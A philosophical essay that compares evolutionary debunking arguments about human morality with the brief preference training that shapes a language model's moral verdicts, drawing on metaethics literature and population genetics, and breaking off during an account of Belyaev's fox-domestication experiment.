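# How deeply brief preference training shapes an AI model's moral dispositions, compared with evolution's long influence on ours

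## Debunking arguments and the stages of model training

Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection favoured certain moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true, and that anyone who learns this has less right to hold them. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, also have moral habits, formed partly by a different kind of selection. People compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. This preference training is brief and comes late in the model's training, whereas natural selection shaped humans over a very long time. Developers also often add a penalty that keeps the model close to how it behaved before preference training.

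Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she refused her sister a loan by falsely claiming to be broke, and asks whether that was wrong. The chatbot answers that she was free to refuse but wrong to lie. If nearly all of this verdict comes from the approval of raters, the people developers pay to choose the better of two responses, a critic could dismiss it as a reflection of whatever raters happened to like. But if the chatbot would have condemned the lie anyway because of the text it first learned from, an argument based on the raters' influence does little to discredit the verdict.

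A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a single answer could be a fluke. The moral disposition behind it matters more. This is a stable tendency, in a person or a model, to judge, advise or act in a certain way on moral matters. To measure something like this, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put many questions on one topic to a model, collect several responses to each, and average how far the responses support, oppose or stay neutral. This method doesn't settle whether a model believes anything. Philosophers aim debunking arguments at beliefs, but a reader who doubts that chatbots have any can ask instead whether the woman should give the verdict any weight.

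### The two premises

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce the argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe exactly that. The belief could still be true by coincidence, and one species of baobab does in fact grow wild there. But you lose your reason for holding the belief, because the pill would have worked just as well if Australia had no baobabs. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes Joyce's own version, in which one pill makes you believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes you believe that he lost. The second pill makes it plain that your belief depends on which pill you swallowed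 and not on what happened in the battle.

The general form, as Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets it out, has two premises:

- *Causal premise.* Some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is "off track": it does not track the truth about p.
- *Conclusion.* The person's belief that p is unjustified.

In the evolutionary version, X is natural selection and p is a moral claim. A debunker might say that people think it wrong to deceive a sister because ancestors with leanings of that sort cooperated better and left more descendants. Cooperating well is not the same as being right about morality, so the belief loses its support. Selection also shaped the human ability to notice boulders, but plausibly it did so in part because people who noticed boulders correctly fared better. Sinclair uses this contrast to show that an evolutionary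 origin does not by itself undermine a belief, and that the kind of explanation determines whether it does.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it seems. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but this doesn't count against relativity. For a debunking argument to work, the off-track process must leave no room for a contribution from processes that do track the truth. Kahane adds a complication: some have speculated that Karl Marx's theory of alienation arose from a painful skin disease. Even if it did, Marx might then have looked for good reasons and found them, and those reasons might have sustained his belief. A debunker therefore has to explain why a belief persists as well as how it began.

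Debunking arguments usually target moral realism, the view that moral claims report facts and that some of those claims are true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism*, 2005). Debunkers mostly attack a stronger version, on which moral truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street (2006) defines realism this way in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. This independence matters because, as Kahane points out, if our deepest attitudes themselves settle what is valuable, it makes little sense to worry that they came from a process, such as natural selection, that fails to track value.

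The same argument can be made about the chatbot. Its causal premise would be that raters' approval explains why the chatbot condemns the lie, and its epistemic premise would be that raters' approval does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad observe that the causal origins of an AI system's values include any human efforts to shape them, and that people often influence others' values in ways that have no connection to truth. Still, neither premise is obvious. The epistemic premise is uncertain because a rater may prefer an answer because it is flattering, but also because it is right. Nobody can judge the causal premise without knowing which stage of a chatbot's training uses raters' judgments.

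### How an assistant is made

Developers train a model in stages, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, lists pretraining, two further rounds of training on the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure then raises the probability of the token that came next. Stories like the woman's appear in novels, advice columns and forum threads, but the only training signal from them is which word followed which. Nobody marks a reply as good or bad, and each word of a cruel reply counts as much as each word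 of a wise one. The text is still hardly neutral. If advice columnists usually tell people to own up, a model has to learn this to predict advice columns well.

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues the text it is given and may never answer a question in it. Asked for the capital of France, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's 2025 textbook on the later stages of training). Given the woman's story, it might write a second letter to the same advice column or a sneering reply from an imaginary commenter.

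All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers assemble prompts with example responses, which people used to write and other models now often supply, and the model learns to imitate the responses. It still learns by predicting the next token, but only the words of the response count. If the examples include a story like the woman's with a reply that calls the lie wrong, the model is trained to predict that reply word by word. If they include nothing of the sort, the model still learns the general manner of an assistant, which is to recognize a question, answer it in a certain tone and stop. Raters haven't compared any responses at this stage, but the examples may already reflect the moral taste of whoever wrote or chose them, so a debunker who blames the raters for everything that happens after pretraining is partly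 wrong.

Comparisons come next. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one (in many current recipes another AI model does the choosing). From these choices developers train a reward model, a model that scores responses. They commonly build it out of the fine-tuned language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

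$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters prefer a response that gently tells the woman the lie was wrong to one that tells her everyone does it. Training then raises the reward model's score for the gentle response relative to the other. The data include the raters' choice but not their reason for it, so the reward model may end up favouring condemnation of lies, gentleness, or some of each. If both responses had condemned the lie, one more warmly than the other, the choice would have provided information about warmth but almost none about lying. The chatbot does not change at this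 stage, because only the reward model is being trained.

Raters' approval shapes the chatbot during preference optimization, the stage that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. The model now receives one score for its whole response to the woman's question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the target in supervised fine-tuning is a curated answer, while in preference optimization it is a ranking of candidates. A ranking also steers the model away from the lower-ranked responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model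 and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Developers usually limit how far preference optimization can move a model. They keep a copy of the model from the start of this stage, called the reference model, and penalize the model in training for departing from it. The size of the penalty depends on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and on a setting, β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. A response that the reference model would hardly ever write needs a much better score to become common than one it already writes often. Developers use the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained without restraint can earn higher scores while its responses get worse. In the case of the woman's question, if the fine-tuned model already tended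 to condemn such lies, the penalty works to preserve that tendency, even if raters would have preferred a more soothing answer. Bhatia and colleagues also study a method, SimPO, that uses no reference model.

Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A fixed rule replaces the learned reward model and returns pass or fail (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), for example according to whether a sum is correct. No such rule can establish whether it was wrong to lie to the sister. If the woman had asked for an answer in under a hundred words, a program could check only the length. This training therefore gives no direct signal on the moral question, and any shift in the verdict is a side effect of training on mathematics, code and similar tasks.

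The stages also don't always come in this order, and a separate stage of preference training doesn't always come last. The last stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed checkable problems with scores from preference reward models. Lambert describes later recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then use them all to train a single final model.

### Two kinds of selection

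Natural selection requires that organisms differ in some trait, that their offspring inherit it, and that the variants leave different numbers of offspring. Inheritance is the hardest of these conditions to apply to morality. Street finds it implausible that anyone inherits a full judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you". Our ancestors could more plausibly have inherited an unreflective pull towards feeding their young or returning a favour, and explicit judgements later built on such pulls. On this view, selection influenced a judgement such as "lying to your sister is wrong" only indirectly, by shaping the feelings that make it easy to accept.

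In preference training, the variants are a language model's different responses to the same prompt. A rater or a reward model rates some of them higher, and training makes responses like those more probable. Nothing reproduces, and there doesn't need to be a population of competing models. Training changes the one set of parameters that produces all the model's answers, so approval of a response about a lie can also change what the model writes about promises, or about an unrelated subject such as cooking. The penalty for diverging from the reference model also has no counterpart in evolution, because natural selection doesn't penalise a creature merely for differing from its ancestors.

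A debunking argument depends on how strong an influence was, but the influence does not strictly need to have lasted long. A single pill undermines the belief about baobabs as thoroughly as any number of generations could, because it settles the belief by itself. This is the sense of strength in Kahane's condition that the off-track process leave no room for anything better. Duration matters because a weak pressure can add up over time to an effect it could not have had in a short while, and because a pressure older than language may have shaped the intuitions that people now use to check their moral beliefs. A long history can also weaken the debunker's case, since it leaves more room for culture and argument to correct what selection began.

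The damage a debunking argument does may depend on how strong the influence is. If evolution explains only some of our evaluative beliefs, and we can roughly gauge its influence on each, Kahane thinks we should lower our confidence in proportion rather than give up on morality altogether. For the chatbot, we therefore need to find out how much the raters contributed. A debunker who starts from their approval has very little to go on if they raised the chance that the chatbot condemns the lie from 90 percent to 95, and much more if they turned an indifferent model into a disapproving one. Even if the raters contributed very little, the verdict could still be open to debunking, because the rest of the explanation would lie largely in the pretraining text, and natural selection had already shaped the people who wrote it.

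## What debunkers mean by a pervasive evolutionary influence

How much natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs is disputed, and debunkers rarely specify how much influence their arguments require. Street comes closest, with her first premise that natural selection has had a "tremendous" influence on the content of human evaluative judgements, so that the whole system is "saturated" with it. Evaluative judgements include moral ones, such as that lying is wrong, and others, such as that one has a reason to stay alive. Street grants that chance, culture and reasoning also shaped these judgements, and she presents her evolutionary account as a hypothesis, with doubts about its details.

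"Tremendous" and "saturated" are hard to test, but Street supports the premise with more definite claims. She argues that natural selection strongly influenced what our ancestors valued, and that the resulting tendencies took hold before anyone could reflect on them. On her account, these tendencies influence our judgements only indirectly, but our judgements would have been different if the tendencies had been different. A critic can reject one of these claims and accept the others.

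### What Street claims

The claim about pressure rests on how badly some values would harm an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. An animal that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon be dead or childless, and its tendencies would die out. Street therefore expects selection to have been "relentless" throughout our ancestry, and she thinks its results are visible today. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that a kindness calls for a kindness in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun whoever did it. She contrasts these judgments with a list of opposites, for example that a kindness is a reason to harm the person who did it. If such opposites had been common instead, that would have been powerful evidence against her. She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to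 treat grooming or shared food as calling for help in return.

This evidence is about populations, and Street warns that natural selection explains why a tendency is widespread, not why a particular person has it. It might explain why people commonly feel they owe a sister something, but not why the woman who lied about the loan feels that way.

The tendencies also came early. Parents fed and defended their young long before any creature could say that they ought to, and Street calls the capacity to make and question such judgements "a relatively late evolutionary add-on". On her account, our ancestors already leaned towards certain values when they began to reflect, so they never considered the possible values with an open mind.

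Street's premise allows for a great deal of moral variety, because other influences can lead people's judgements far from these leanings, and anyone who notices a leaning can decide to resist it. In a note, she suggests that selection probably favoured flexibility above all, with strong predispositions only on core matters such as survival, offspring and reciprocity.

Street does insist that if our basic tendencies had been very different in their general content, our considered judgements would have been very different too, in loosely corresponding ways. She imagines that if we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like bonobos, sex with many partners would seem called for in all kinds of circumstances. If we had evolved more like social insects,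 each of us would feel an overwhelming pull to serve the community and would see our own survival as good only so far as it was useful to others. Street thinks these tendencies would have shaped the reflective morality of such creatures. She adds that her argument needs only this counterfactual, and that she does not have to trace exactly how a tendency becomes a judgement.

Nobody can rerun evolution to check, and the biologist Jeffrey Schloss, writing about similar examples, doubts that such moralists are even possible. He thinks a capacity for moral judgement evolves only in animals with a particular combination of long lives, dependent infants, lasting pair bonds and other features that would make them much like us. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, replies that if biology constrains moral judgement so tightly, this only strengthens the claim that evolution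 shaped it. That is a fair answer on the general point, but if no lion-like moralist could exist, imagining one is a weak test of how closely our own judgements follow our tendencies.

### Reasoning with contaminated tools

One objection is that people have thought about ethics for thousands of years and changed their minds a great deal, so they may have corrected whatever selection got wrong. Street discusses this objection using the image of a boat bound for Bermuda. If wind and tide alone set its course, the boat will arrive only by luck, but a sailor with a compass can correct for them, and reason might be our compass. Street agrees that reflection has greatly altered what people value, but she denies that it gives them a way to correct their values that is independent of selection's influence.

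We reflect on a value by testing it against our other values. The woman might ask whether her lie was unfair, whether it hurt her sister, or whether she would resent the same treatment, and each question relies on another judgement about what matters. If natural selection pushed all of these judgements in directions unrelated to moral truth, comparing them may make them consistent but won't make them true. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

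Her reply works only if the influence is widespread. If selection had distorted only people's judgements about relatives, they could use their judgements about strangers to correct them. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, defends the contaminated-tools argument and accepts that he must show the influence is widespread. Like Kahane, he thinks the argument requires that evolution both helped form our moral beliefs and kept anything sensitive to the truth from guiding them.

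William FitzPatrick, a realist, denies that evolution did this. He thinks people condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because careful training and reflection have enabled them to recognise that it is cruel and unjust. McKay asks where they got the idea that cruelty makes an act wrong. If they got it from earlier reflection, the same question arises about that reflection. If they got it from emotion, they got it from something evolution shaped. McKay compares the moral thinker to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have handed over bad data. Careful thought will not fix the data. The scientist could still draw on knowledge from other experiments, but McKay argues that a moral thinker has no other source to draw on.

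FitzPatrick objects that this assumes the starting points are bad. McKay answers that he assumes only that they are probably misleading, given their origin. But then the argument depends heavily on the empirical claim that they all have that origin.

### The search for untainted beliefs

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, makes that dependence explicit. Though a realist himself, he reconstructs the debunkers' case premise by premise. Premise D5 reads: "Evolutionary forces have thoroughly shaped our moral faculties in doxastically discriminating ways." An influence is doxastically discriminating if it disposes people to hold some beliefs on a topic rather than others. Evolution shaped chemists' brains but did not push them towards particular beliefs about chemistry, so their evolutionary origins cast no doubt on those beliefs. The philosopher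 Justin Clarke-Doane thinks the debunkers' argument does not require any actual influence, but Shafer-Landau keeps D5 because he thinks good evidence of such an influence is what would make the argument believable.

Shafer-Landau then argues that if debunkers can tell which moral beliefs come from selection, they should also be able to tell which do not. If some moral beliefs are free of evolutionary influence, and we can identify them and have good reason to hold them, we could use them as benchmarks for judging the rest. He calls this the Natural Reply.

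Beliefs that qualify are hard to find. Michael Huemer has proposed formal ones, such as the belief that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Such beliefs are hard to doubt, but nobody could infer from them that the woman should not have lied. Shafer-Landau wants beliefs with more content. Debunkers infer that a belief has an evolutionary origin mainly from its being adaptive, so he looks for beliefs that seem to bring no reproductive advantage. His candidates include beliefs about kindness to small animals, concern for distant peoples and future generations, and speaking truth to power.

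A debunker can answer that a belief that brings no advantage may still come from a trait that did. Selection might have favoured sympathy because it made people look after their children and allies, and sympathy could later extend to mice and to people not yet born. The belief that we should be kind to mice would then be an indirect product of selection. This fits well with Street's view that selection influences full judgements only indirectly.

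Shafer-Landau concedes that some explanations of this kind may be right. But debunkers would need one for every well-supported belief that looks useless for reproduction, and he thinks they are very far from having them. If they insist that one must always exist, their theory becomes untestable, because they would count adaptive beliefs as direct products of selection and all others as indirect products. He concludes that D5 is "far from well confirmed". This seems right about the evidence, although it means the realist's defence depends on what researchers find.

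McKay raises a different problem for the benchmarks by asking what produced these beliefs if selection did not. If they came from random drift, nobody would have a reason to trust them, and they can't have come from reasoning because they are supposed to be its starting points. He also thinks that animals acquire truth-tracking abilities mainly because selection favours them, so a belief's independence from selection counts against it. This is a real difficulty for the Natural Reply, but the objection is now that we know of nothing that made us reliable about kindness to mice, rather than that selection misled us about it.

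Joyce, the philosopher behind the belief pills, offers debunkers a way to avoid the search. He holds that selection gave humans the capacity to think in moral terms, because people who saw cooperation as an obligation were less easily tempted to cheat. Every moral belief, whatever its content, would then depend on a capacity that debunkers consider suspect. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation, presents this as the deeper challenge for realists and one that requires a less detailed evolutionary story.

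### Whether selection did the shaping

Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt both stories. If a distinct moral sense had evolved, they would expect people everywhere to separate moral rules from mere conventions in roughly the same way. But in research by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, Brazilians judged some unusual private sexual acts immoral, while Americans found them merely unconventional. Brain-imaging researchers have also failed to find an area that is active in all moral judgements and only in those. Levy and Levy admit that an evolved moral sense doesn't require a dedicated brain area, but the absence of one makes such a sense less likely.

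Their first argument against Street is the pace of moral change. Attitudes to slavery, women's standing and gay people have shifted within centuries or even decades, far too fast for genetic evolution. They regard culture as the main driver and report that most scientists and philosophers who work on the subject agree. The speed shows that something other than genes changed these judgements, but not what people relied on when they changed their minds. If some people turned against slavery out of sympathy with the enslaved, their new conclusion could have rested on a very old form of sympathy.

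Levy and Levy also suspect Street of choosing examples that suit her argument. Many people believe that racism is deplorable or that one should not eat meat, and it is hard to see how either belief helps anyone to reproduce. Hardly anyone believes that a man may kill his stepchildren, though that belief might well help him to reproduce. Street can attribute these mismatches to culture and reflection, but the more often she does so, the weaker her list of adaptive judgements becomes as evidence of a pervasive evolutionary influence.

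Nor do the biological theories she cites reach as far as beliefs. To explain why people favour relatives, she appeals to kin selection, the theory that a gene can spread by making its carriers help others who share it. Its core is Hamilton's rule, on which selection favours a sacrifice when

$$rB - C > 0$$

where *r* is the genetic relatedness of the two individuals, *B* is the benefit to the one who receives help and *C* is the cost to the one who gives it, both measured in reproductive success. Full sisters have an *r* of one half, so selection favours helping a sister only when she gains more than twice what the help costs. The rule therefore predicts conflict between relatives as well as generosity. It is also a rule about behaviour. It might predict whether one sister lends to another, but it contains nothing about whether either of them thinks she ought to. The models of reciprocal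 altruism that Street uses to explain returned favours have the same limitation, and nearly all of them describe just two individuals at a time.

Levy and Levy's last objection is that the supposed moral universals do not hold up when examined closely. Almost every society forbids incest, but societies disagree about which relatives count. All or nearly all restrict harm, but some permit it against outsiders, or against women or disabled people within the group. When researchers asked people in many societies to divide money in economic games, the offers varied substantially. A rule as minimal as "do not harm others indiscriminately" may be universal, but intelligent beings could have arrived at it independently, much as people everywhere cover their heads in strong sun.

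Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, replies that we should expect this kind of variation. He adopts a model from Chandra Sripada in which selection gave humans a general capacity to acquire norms, along with biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. An inherited aversion to sex with close relatives would lead most societies to adopt some incest rule, but local history would determine whether the rule covered cousins. His main evidence for the aversion comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together almost never married one another, even though nobody had told them not to. Levy and Levy note that other researchers have questioned this mechanism.

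In his reply, Dale defends only the claim that natural selection explains *most* of our moral beliefs, and explains them "to a significant extent". This weaker claim answers the objection from variety, but he admits that it may support the debunker less than the original premise did. If some beliefs are free of the biases, they could become benchmarks for the Natural Reply.

A debunker might instead appeal to culture. McKay argues that cultural selection is as insensitive to moral truth as biological selection. For example, a belief that contraception is wrong can spread because those who hold it have more children. Levy and Levy are less sure, since people who learn from one another can respond to evidence and consistency, as they evidently do in science. Hopster recommends that debunkers use history as well as biology, and ask whether the best explanation of how we came by our moral views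 includes moral truths. This may be the debunker's most defensible position, but it is no longer specifically evolutionary, and it needs a separate argument for each kind of cause.

Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, shares many of these doubts but draws a more sceptical conclusion. Street likens an evaluative judgement to a Venus flytrap's reflex, since both link a circumstance to a useful response. Isserow objects that moral judgements vary far too much with upbringing and culture for the comparison to hold. She adds that Street moves quickly from animal tendencies to human reflection and leaves out much that must have happened in between, such as the arrival of language and better impulse control. The biologist Francisco Ayala offers one alternative history. He thinks that morality is a by-product of general intelligence, including an ability to foresee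 consequences that helped our ancestors make tools. If he is right, realists could say that we find moral truths with the same powers of reasoning that we use elsewhere.

Isserow thinks we can't yet tell from the evidence which of these histories is correct, and that this ignorance is itself a threat to moral knowledge. She imagines Leia, who has taken a pill in an experiment. It may be a placebo or a drug that makes her beliefs about the colours of shapes unrelated to their real colours. Leia looks at a square and judges that it is yellow. Isserow denies that Leia knows this, even if the square is yellow, because Leia has no idea which pill she took. People who can't tell whether their moral faculties have a debunking history would be in the same position.

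The comparison is persuasive only if the bad history would cut the link between moral belief and moral truth as completely as the drug cuts the link between belief and colour. Isserow grants debunkers, for the sake of argument, that their histories would destroy moral knowledge. But if selection had only biased some moral judgements, its effect would be more like a slight tint in Leia's glasses. So even an argument from ignorance needs an estimate of how strong the influence would have been.

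### Length of time as evidence

Street's argument does not require a long influence, just as Leia could lose her knowledge to a pill she took an hour ago. At the end of her paper, Street writes that any causal influence on our values could create the same dilemma for realists under two conditions, neither of which concerns duration. The influence must be extensive enough to lead to scepticism if it is distorting, and science must offer a better explanation of our values than the hypothesis that they track independent moral truths.

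How long an influence lasted matters only as evidence that it was large or came early, and a long influence may not be a deep one. If selection mostly favoured flexibility, as Street suspects, it may have fixed relatively little of what people value, even over a very long time. A brief influence could also, in principle, be deep. If a freak event had given our ancestors the same tendencies in a single generation, and reflection had then begun from those tendencies, the counterfactual would hold just as well and the tools of reflection would be just as contaminated.

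For the contaminated-tools argument, it matters more that the influence reached the judgements from which reflection starts than that it came first. Coming first is one way to reach them. A later influence could also reach them, but it would have to change those judgements themselves, not just a few of the conclusions people drew from them.

### Four measures of depth

"Tremendous" is too vague for comparing natural selection with the preference training of a chatbot. Depth can mean at least four things. Street gives two of these meanings, and the comparison requires two more.

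- *Cost* is how little training or information a change takes. This is an addition, since Street has no use for it. If a handful of examples is enough to make a chatbot condemn lies, the training probably drew on something the model had already learned.
- *Breadth* is how much else changes. It comes from Street's claim that evolutionary influence saturates our values, and the contaminated-tools argument depends on it. Training that alters a chatbot's verdict on lying is broad if it also alters what the chatbot writes about loyalty, promises and fairness.
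- *Dependence* is whether the values would have been different had the influence been different. This is Street's counterfactual. With humans we can only imagine the lion-like version, but developers can train two copies of a chatbot on opposite preferences and compare the answers.
- *Durability* is whether the values survive pressure and further training. It resembles the early entrenchment that Street describes, but it is an addition too. She argues that our tendencies are old and that our judgements reflect them, and she allows that people can resist them.

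An influence can be deep by one of these measures and shallow by another. Your belief that baobabs are native to Australia depends entirely on the pill that caused it, because a different pill would have given you a different belief. But the pill changes only that one belief, and you might give it up as soon as you learned about the pill.

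## Strength and duration of selection in evolution

When Street describes selection on our ancestors' values as relentless, she implies that it was both strong and long-lasting. Population geneticists measure strength and duration separately. Strength is the selection coefficient, *s*, the proportional reproductive advantage of one variant over another per generation. If people with one version of a gene leave 101 surviving children for every 100 left by people with another, *s* is 0.01, or 1 percent. Duration is the number of generations the advantage lasts.

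### How a small advantage adds up

Imagine a gene with two versions, one of which makes its carriers slightly readier to help a sister. If a fraction *p* of the population has the helpful version, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). In each generation its carriers leave 1 + *s* descendants for every one that the others leave, so the odds grow by that factor:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = (1+s)\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

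In logarithms, the repeated multiplication becomes addition. Each generation adds ln(1 + *s*) to the log-odds, and after *t* generations of constant selection the total log-odds shift is

$$t\,\ln(1+s) \approx ts \quad \text{for small } s.$$

A variant that 1 percent of the population carries has odds of 1 to 99. To reach 99 percent, its odds must grow 9,801-fold, which is a log-odds shift of 9.19. An advantage of 1 percent adds 0.00995 per generation, so the climb takes about 924 generations, or roughly 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Other strengths give other times:

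| Selection coefficient | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,195 | 230,000 |
| 0.01 | 924 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 570 |

For small advantages, strength and duration are almost perfectly interchangeable, so selection that is ten times as strong produces the same change in about a tenth of the time. The formula is a simplification, because people carry two copies of most genes and one copy can mask the other, but this mainly changes the path a variant's frequency takes over time.

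Log-odds also measure change more fairly than percentages do. A variant with a 1 percent advantage takes about 241 generations to go from a frequency of 1 percent to 10 percent but only 82 more to reach 20 percent, although selection is equally strong throughout. If a chatbot's chance of condemning a lie rises from 90 percent to 95, its log-odds rise by 0.75, a change that would take 75 generations with a 1 percent advantage.

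Many genes usually influence a behavioural tendency, and so does upbringing. Breeders therefore often ignore individual genes and follow the trait itself, using the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the trait's average among the chosen parents and its average in the whole population. The response, *R*, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, *h²*, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

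Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness on a ten-point scale. The average fox scores 4, the breeder mates only foxes that average 7, and the heritability (*h²*) is 0.35. The selection differential *S* is then 3, the response *R* is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, and the next generation should average 5.05. A more lenient breeder, whose chosen parents averaged only 0.03 points above the mean in each generation, would need about a hundred generations to make the same gain. If the foxes differed only because of how people had treated them, *h²* would be zero and even very strict selection would not make the next generation tamer.

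The equation is most reliable for one generation at a time, because selection can use up the heritable variation it depends on. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note that extremely strong artificial selection may speed up the immediate response but reduce the long-term response, because the population loses genetic diversity.

### Why very weak selection loses to chance

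In any finite population, some carriers of a variant have many children and others have none, for reasons unrelated to the variant. Drift is the resulting random change in the variant's frequency. In a population of 1,000 organisms with one copy of each gene, if half carry a variant with an advantage of 0.0001, selection raises the variant's share by an average of 0.0025 percentage points per generation. Drift typically moves the share up or down by about 1.6 points, over 600 times as much.

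Drift alone usually eliminates one of the two variants within a few thousand generations. Selection's small pushes all go in one direction while drift's random steps partly cancel out, but the pushes would still need about 400,000 generations to match the random steps. Once a variant is lost, selection has nothing to act on until a mutation reintroduces it, and then chance again mostly determines the outcome.

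The effect of selection depends on *Ns*, the population size multiplied by the selection coefficient. In Hledík and colleagues' model of a gene with two variants, where mutation keeps turning each into the other, the long-run effect of selection rises most steeply around *Ns* = 1. Far below that point, selection moves the favoured variant's average frequency away from one half by only about *Ns*/2. In the population of 1,000, *Ns* is 0.1, so the average settles near 55 percent and stays there, however many more generations pass. Kimura (1991), in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution*, attributes the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes at the molecular level to drift, the random spread of variants that are neither better nor worse than the alternatives.

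Traits that depend on many genes are an important exception. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites in their genomes, each with a favoured variant whose *Ns* was only 0.4. At any one site, selection raised the favoured variant's frequency modestly, to roughly two-thirds instead of one half. Across all 1,000 sites, these shifts moved the trait much further than chance plausibly could. A debunker who thinks that our moral leanings depend on thousands of genes therefore doesn't need to find strong selection on any one gene, but does need to find consistent selection on the leaning itself, because the small effects add up only if they push it in the same direction.

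### Counting what selection adds to a genome

Log-odds describe what happens to one variant. To add up the effects of selection across a whole genome, researchers count bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early attempt at this in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He counted log₂(1/*p*) bits for a variant that starts at frequency *p* and takes over the population, or 6.6 bits if it starts at 1 percent. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

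Kimura's count is closely related to an earlier result by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains Haldane's finding that selection needs the same total number of deaths to establish a variant, however strong the selection is. Stronger selection concentrates those deaths into fewer generations. Kimura pointed out that this total equals the information gained.

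*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) includes an objection to this way of counting. A choice between two types of organism can supply at most one bit, yet Kimura's formula can give far more simply because one type started out rare. Hledík and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing evolution under selection with what drift and mutation would have produced alone. They measure the gap with KL divergence, the same quantity that developers penalize in preference training:

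$$D = \sum_g \psi(g)\,\log_2 \frac{\psi(g)}{\varphi(g)}$$

Here ψ(*g*) is the probability of finding genotype *g* under selection, and φ(*g*) is its probability without selection. *D* is zero if selection makes no difference, and two bits if selection makes one DNA letter certain at a site where all four would otherwise be equally likely. For the shift from 50 percent to 55 percent in the population of 1,000, *D* is about 0.007 bits.

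Hledík and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast this information can grow, which depends on the size of the population and on how much its members differ in reproductive success. For a population with an effective size of about 10,000 and modest differences in reproductive success, the limit would allow 6 × 10⁸ bits in about a million generations, a tenth of the most a human genome could hold. They doubt that anything near this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong, and strong selection gains information less efficiently, and because changes in the direction of selection could have undone earlier gains.

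These figures cover everything selection affects, from blood proteins to the shape of the hip, so they are not estimates of moral influence. Nobody knows what share of the bits relates to caring for kin or resenting cheats. The count also doesn't measure how much each bit matters. A single bit could determine whether an animal approaches or avoids strangers, while thousands of others might only adjust its digestion.

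### Foxes bred for friendliness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment at Novosibirsk, in Siberia, to find out how quickly strong selection could change a social disposition. He started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred them for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. The team then sorted the foxes into classes, the lowest for those that fled or bit, the middle for those that put up with handling, and the highest for those that wagged their tails and whined at people.

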